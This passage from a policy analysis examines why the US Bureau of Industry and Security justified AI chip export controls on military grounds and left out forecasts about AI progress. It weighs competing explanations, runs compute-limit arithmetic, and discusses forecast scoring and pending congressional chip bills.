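Officials may also have left out a forecast to avoid telling China how important they thought AI would be. If China had known, it might have spent more on its own chips or bought more American ones before the controls took effect. For this to work, officials had to keep quiet everywhere, but Sullivan and Chhabra both discussed AI in public before the rule came out. China had also already set a national goal of leading the world in AI.

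Officials more plausibly wanted to reassure China and its trading partners. Kendler and Estevez both presented the rule in October 2022 as a matter of security, not economics. A prediction that AI would decide which country led the world economy would have contradicted that message. This version of the signaling explanation fits both the speeches and the preamble. It also resembles the explanations based on trade law and allies, since a WTO panel and a Dutch minister would have wanted to hear the same thing.

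### Officials may have meant what they wrote

The simplest explanation is that BIS left out a forecast because most people who approved the rule did so for other reasons. Officials in 2022 did not agree on how quickly AI would improve, and some had barely thought about it. Even an official who took AGI seriously could still consider missile design a sufficient reason to restrict chips.

If this explanation is right, officials and lawmakers should give the same military reasons where ECRA, trade law and clearance don't apply, and they often do. Estevez talked about radar and guided weapons when answering questions in 2022. Lawmakers can give any reason they like for a policy, and many give a military one. In late 2026, members of Congress who wanted tighter controls still feared that China would use the chips to strengthen its military, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw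 export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026), a Reuters story reposted by ChinaTechNews.

Chhabra later said that export controls could not much affect nuclear modeling. That remark and the breadth of the rule both count against this explanation, but neither shows that officials were thinking of AGI. Someone who expected China's military to buy ordinary commercial AI would also have wanted a broad rule, for military reasons.

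Recent sales raise a different doubt about whether officials meant what they wrote. The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved shipments of thousands of H200s to companies that the Pentagon alleges are backed by China's military. ChinaTechNews names Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD among them. Baker McKenzie notes that applicants for these licenses must certify that the chips aren't intended for military users and that such users won't get remote access to them. Officials may have thought the certifications were enough, or may have disagreed with the Pentagon about the companies, but they did not treat an alleged military link as a reason to refuse every sale.

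These approvals are weak evidence about 2022, when other people ran BIS. They also don't support a hidden forecast over the published military reason, because an official who expected AI to give some country a decisive advantage within a few years would have had at least as much reason to refuse the sales as one concerned about military use.

### Which explanations can the record separate?

The explanations differ most in their predictions about whether officials also gave military reasons outside the rules and whether forecasts became more common between 2022 and January 2025.

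| Explanation | Military reasons outside the rules? | More forecasts by January 2025? | What internal records would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with ECRA | Not required | No, because the Act's purposes stayed the same | Lawyers citing the Act |
| Trade law | Yes, since China could quote any official | No, especially after China's complaint | Comments about Article XXI |
| Allies | Yes, when allies were listening | Yes, once key allies had acted | Comments about allied reactions |
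| Clearance | Less often, since individuals can speak freely | Yes, as agencies published assessments | Reviewers softening or cutting forecasts |
| Secrecy and signaling | Yes | Yes, once officials had less to conceal | A fuller classified explanation |
| Sincere military reasons | Yes | Yes, as officials changed their minds | The same reasons in private |

Officials usually gave military reasons outside the rules, and forecasts became more common by January 2025. ECRA and trade law are the weakest explanations on this test because neither explains the change over time. They could still have affected the wording of individual sentences. A lawyer who accepted a forecast in 2025 might well have insisted on tying it to a hostile user and citing an official source.

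The remaining explanations are much harder to tell apart, partly because ChatGPT came out between the first two big rules. Its release changed what officials believed, gave the agencies something to assess, and made AI's importance obvious to China and the allies. These changes all happened at about the same time, and any of them could have led BIS to write more about AI.

The review process and sincere disagreement between departments may be parts of the same explanation. If the Energy Department doubted a forecast in 2022 and the White House believed it, a shared preamble would probably leave it out, and both explanations would be correct. They would differ only if every department believed the forecast and the review process still removed it, perhaps because nobody had published it before.

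Chhabra, the only official known to have explained the choice directly, said nuclear modeling was the easiest reason for people to understand. His explanation fits several rows of the table. He didn't say which people he meant, and they could have been reviewers in other departments, allied ministers, members of Congress or the public.

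## What follows when a forecast is left out?

When BIS leaves a forecast out of a chip rule, critics mostly dispute the military reason for the rule, and nobody can check later whether officials predicted AI's development correctly. The omission may also have made the controls easier to loosen in January 2026, though politics and money probably mattered more. Fuller disclosure would solve some of these problems but create new ones.

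### The argument over China's military

In July 2025 a CNN interviewer asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, whether selling the company's chips to China would help it "supercharge" its weapons (CNN, 2025). Huang said Americans didn't have to worry about China's military using the chips. He said it "simply can't rely on" American technology, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. He added that China's engineers had already built plenty of supercomputers, so its military didn't need Nvidia's chips.

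Huang was addressing military use, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s Huang Says China’s Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips* (2025) describes as "the largest concern Washington has cited" for its restrictions.

His point about reliance is partly right. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) called it optimistic, but noted that the United States had just imposed and lifted controls on chip design software within a month, which would make any army wary. China's government has also discouraged reliance on American chips. Introl, a company that installs data center hardware, reports in its post *BIS Export Policy Shift* that Chinese officials responded to the January 2026 rule by blocking H200s at customs and warning companies not to buy them unless necessary.

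A chip keeps working after sales stop. If China's navy used the imaginary X1 chip to train a sonar model this year, an American ban next year wouldn't erase the model. The fear of a cutoff matters more for equipment an army has to keep replacing.

Supporters of the controls also reply that nobody can reliably separate military from civilian computing, so the limits have to cover the whole country. Chhabra, the former White House official, made a version of this argument when he said China's military would end up using commercial AI. Shortly before the CNN interview, senators had asked Huang not to meet companies that work with China's military, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*. That request assumes Huang could tell which companies those were, but a chip supplier may never find out that a cloud provider rents the same servers to an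 online shop and a missile designer.

This reply deals with reliance better than with capacity. If China's military already has all the computing power it can use, restricting civilian buyers won't weaken it. A supporter of country-wide limits then has to argue that more computing power will keep making military AI better, so even the military case for those limits needs a forecast about AI.

### The rebuttal a forecast would need

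Suppose BIS had written, "Within five years, AI systems trained on these chips will do most scientific research better than people." It would hardly matter whether China's army trusted American suppliers, since Chinese companies and laboratories could gain the advantage without it. A critic would have to argue something else:

- AI won't improve that fast.
- China can build such systems without American chips.
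- The United States gains more from having Chinese developers depend on its technology than from slowing them down.
- It doesn't matter much which country gets there first.

Huang made the last two arguments in the same interview. He said that half the world's AI developers are Chinese and the United States would lead by getting them to build on American technology. When asked whether it matters who gets there first, he said, "in the final analysis, I don't think it does."

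That could be a good answer to a forecast if AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, since being a year or two ahead may then not be worth much. It would be a bad answer if the leading country could use its AI to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. Bloomberg Law and Tom's Hardware both put Huang's claim about the military in their headlines instead. Two headlines are weak evidence about a debate, and the interviewer chose the questions, but a forecast in the Federal Register would have given people an official claim to ask Huang about.

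### Which reason fits a limit of 12 million TPP?

The November 2026 rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP for data centers serving companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, and we can compare that number with the reason given for it. Morrison Foerster notes that data centers networked to work as one count together toward the limit. In the reasons that open the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to keep chips from being used for such companies "at a computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced models.

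Here is a rough estimate of what a data center at the limit could train:

1. Developers often train models with 16-bit numbers. Dividing 12 million by 16 gives a peak speed of 750,000 trillion operations per second.
2. If a training run achieves 40% of the peak, the speed is 300,000 trillion operations per second.
3. Over 90 days, that adds up to about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, which this data center could do in about 12 days. But the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights started at 10²⁶ training operations, which would take it more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both times.

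The limit is therefore about 40 times lower than it would need to be if BIS only wanted to stop 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations. A purely military reason doesn't explain the limit well either. A single server with eight H200s can run DeepSeek's R1, a large Chinese model, and the limit allows about 95 such servers. A navy that wants to sort sonar recordings may need only one. A control aimed at military users would depend on who the customer is, however little computing it rents, and would not restrict harmless companies. BIS has other controls that work this way.

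The way BIS counts the 12 million suggests that officials may care about how much AI China can run as well as how good its best model is. Twelve Chinese startups renting 50 chips each, at the January rule's performance ceiling, would together exceed the limit, although none of them could train a leading model. Officials may, for example, expect large numbers of AI agents to do much of a country's research or hacking.

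A skeptic could argue against inferring too much from the number, because BIS may have picked a low limit just to leave a margin for error.

BIS will also review license applications case by case, so officials can still ask about military customers then. On balance, the limit fits a forecast somewhat better than a military-use reason, but it fits neither closely.

The missing forecast makes it harder to dispute the threshold, which Morrison Foerster expects to be a key issue in the public comments due by January 19, 2027. BIS's opening reasons don't name a level of AI capability that the limit should keep out of reach, so a company that thinks 12 million is too low has no official target to measure it against.

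### A forecast that someone could check

In June 2025 Huang complained that the export controls weren't achieving their goals, "whatever those goals are." He said the goals "have to be well-articulated and tested over time" (Fortune, 2025). He had a commercial interest in selling chips, but the demand is reasonable because outsiders otherwise have to supply the goal themselves. Morrison Foerster connects the November rule with an economic and military struggle. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, connects it with growing concern about AI's dangers in hacking and bioweapon design. People who accepted different accounts could disagree about whether the same outcome made the rule a success.

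Publishing a vague forecast wouldn't help much. "AI systems trained on these chips may give a decisive advantage within five years" is almost impossible to score, because "may" is compatible with any result and people will disagree about what counts as "decisive." If BIS had wanted a checkable version in October 2022, it could have written:

"By October 7, 2027, at least one AI system will take control of half the computer networks in a government test, without human help. Professional hackers will need about a week to break into each network. We put the chance of this at 70%."

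The government would have to design the test in advance, keep the details from AI developers and run it regularly. It could then grade forecasts with the Brier score, a common measure that squares the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast would score 0.09 if a system passed and 0.49 if none did. One score is weak evidence, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions will fail 30% of the time. After a few dozen forecasts, Congress would have a fair idea of how much to trust the forecasters.

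A chip control also depends on a prediction about its own effect, such as "The best Chinese system will pass this test at least 18 months after the best American one." If systems from both countries passed in the same month, the control would not have produced the predicted delay, even though officials were right about AI's progress. Readers could not detect that mistake if officials had stated in the preamble only that China's military uses advanced computing.

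Military reasons can be checked too. BIS could predict that a control will delay a particular missile program by two years, though the evidence would probably be secret.

### Did military reasons make the controls easier to loosen?

Officials who restrict a chip because of who might use it can later allow sales by adding conditions on the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security did this in January 2026, when it made the H200 easier to sell to China. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in the press release that sales "under controlled conditions" would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." He didn't have to dispute the 2022 claims about weapons, because he could say that the conditions would keep the chips away from the military. A buyer's certificate would not address a forecast that AI trained by ordinary Chinese companies would soon give China a decisive advantage.

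However, BIS might have ignored such a forecast. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court said that an agency must explain itself more fully when a new policy contradicts the factual findings behind the old one. That duty comes from the APA, but ECRA exempts BIS from the relevant parts. BIS dropped the weapons language from its January preamble without explanation. It could have dropped a forecast in the same way, and the main consequence would have been embarrassment.

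The AI Diffusion Rule is also evidence against the idea that forecasts make controls last. It made bold claims about future AI, but BIS abandoned it within four months and never enforced it. Much of the 2022 system, which BIS had justified with military reasons, is still in force. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forecasts, though, because the AI Diffusion Rule also angered allies and much of the chip industry.

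Events probably mattered more than either kind of reason. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule BIS released days later the first policy response to the scandal around him. Part of that scandal concerned Nvidia's deals with a company called Megaspeed, and Johnson reports that some of the chips may have gone to China. Officials had already been arguing about tighter controls for months, but the scandal made further delay harder. The military reasons were available in both January and November, but they did not prevent the loosening and do not explain the timing of the tightening.

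### Making BIS explain more

In advice on court challenges, Moloney recommends that BIS cite specific ECRA clauses and give the facts behind a decision. Moloney also wants BIS to name the agencies whose judgment it relied on. Several departments vote on additions to the Entity List, and they differ on what threatens national security. Moloney also proposes an annual report to Congress and the public, modeled on the reports of the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies. That committee sends Congress a detailed report and releases a less detailed one to the public.

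These proposals concern listings of particular companies and would need changes to work for chip rules. A listed company can dispute a claim about its own conduct, but a claim about AI in 2030 isn't about any company. A requirement to cite ECRA's clauses might also just add more military language. The annual report is more promising, because BIS could give Congress its dated forecasts in the detailed version and then report each year on how the earlier ones turned out.

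### Writing the limits into law

Congress could also take some of these decisions away from BIS. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. It would extend export controls to people in China, Russia and some other countries who use controlled chips through the cloud. The November rule partly overlaps with the bill because it restricts the chips that go into data centers. A later administration could repeal that rule as quickly as BIS issued it, but it could not repeal the act if it became law.

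In July, lawmakers moved to add three more bills to the annual defense bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) credits Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, with getting the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version. An earlier form of that act would have given Congress 30 days to block a chip license, according to Introl. The December version would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, a generation newer than the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

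Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on December 3, which Politico called "a significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed to be added to the defense bill, though Congress still had to pass it. Democrats also want tighter controls, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes them pressing Trump on the issue in September. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argues for passing the bill without the chip limits because he thinks they would harm the American AI chip industry.

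Lawmakers could put a forecast in the law, because they don't have to fit their reasons to ECRA's purposes. They could also give no reasons. A statutory ban would be harder to loosen than a BIS rule, which is a disadvantage if AI progress slows or Chinese chipmakers catch up. The 18-month period reduces this disadvantage, because Congress could review the evidence again before deciding whether to extend the ban. Congress would learn more from that review if someone had written down beforehand what they expected AI to be able to do by then.

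### The case against saying more

The most familiar objection to publishing a forecast is the need for secrecy. Moloney, who favors more openness, accepts that the government withholds its reasons for removing companies from the Entity List mainly to protect confidential decisions about foreign adversaries. A detailed forecast could also help people evade a control. If BIS revealed that it was worried about training runs on 20,000 chips, a smuggler would know to keep each cluster smaller than that.

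A forecast can also look wrong because the policy worked. Suppose BIS predicted that by 2027 China would have an AI system that could disable power grids, then restricted the chips China needed to build it. If no such system appeared, critics would call the prediction a false alarm. BIS could avoid this by predicting what the best AI system anywhere will do, or what China would achieve without the control, but nobody can observe the second outcome once the control is in place.

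Officials who expect a public score may also protect themselves by predicting only what is nearly certain. A forecast that "AI will be better at writing code in 2030" would score very well but give Congress no useful information. Good forecasts also take staff time, and BIS has little to spare. Moloney found only three staff members listed for the committee that decides on the Entity List.

BIS could avoid some of these problems by including a dated forecast in the advance notice that ECRA already requires it to send to two congressional committees. The committees could keep the forecast confidential until its date had passed, then publish it with the result. This would protect most secrets and still let people judge the officials' record. But the committees would have to remember to publish the forecast years later, even if it might embarrass their own party.
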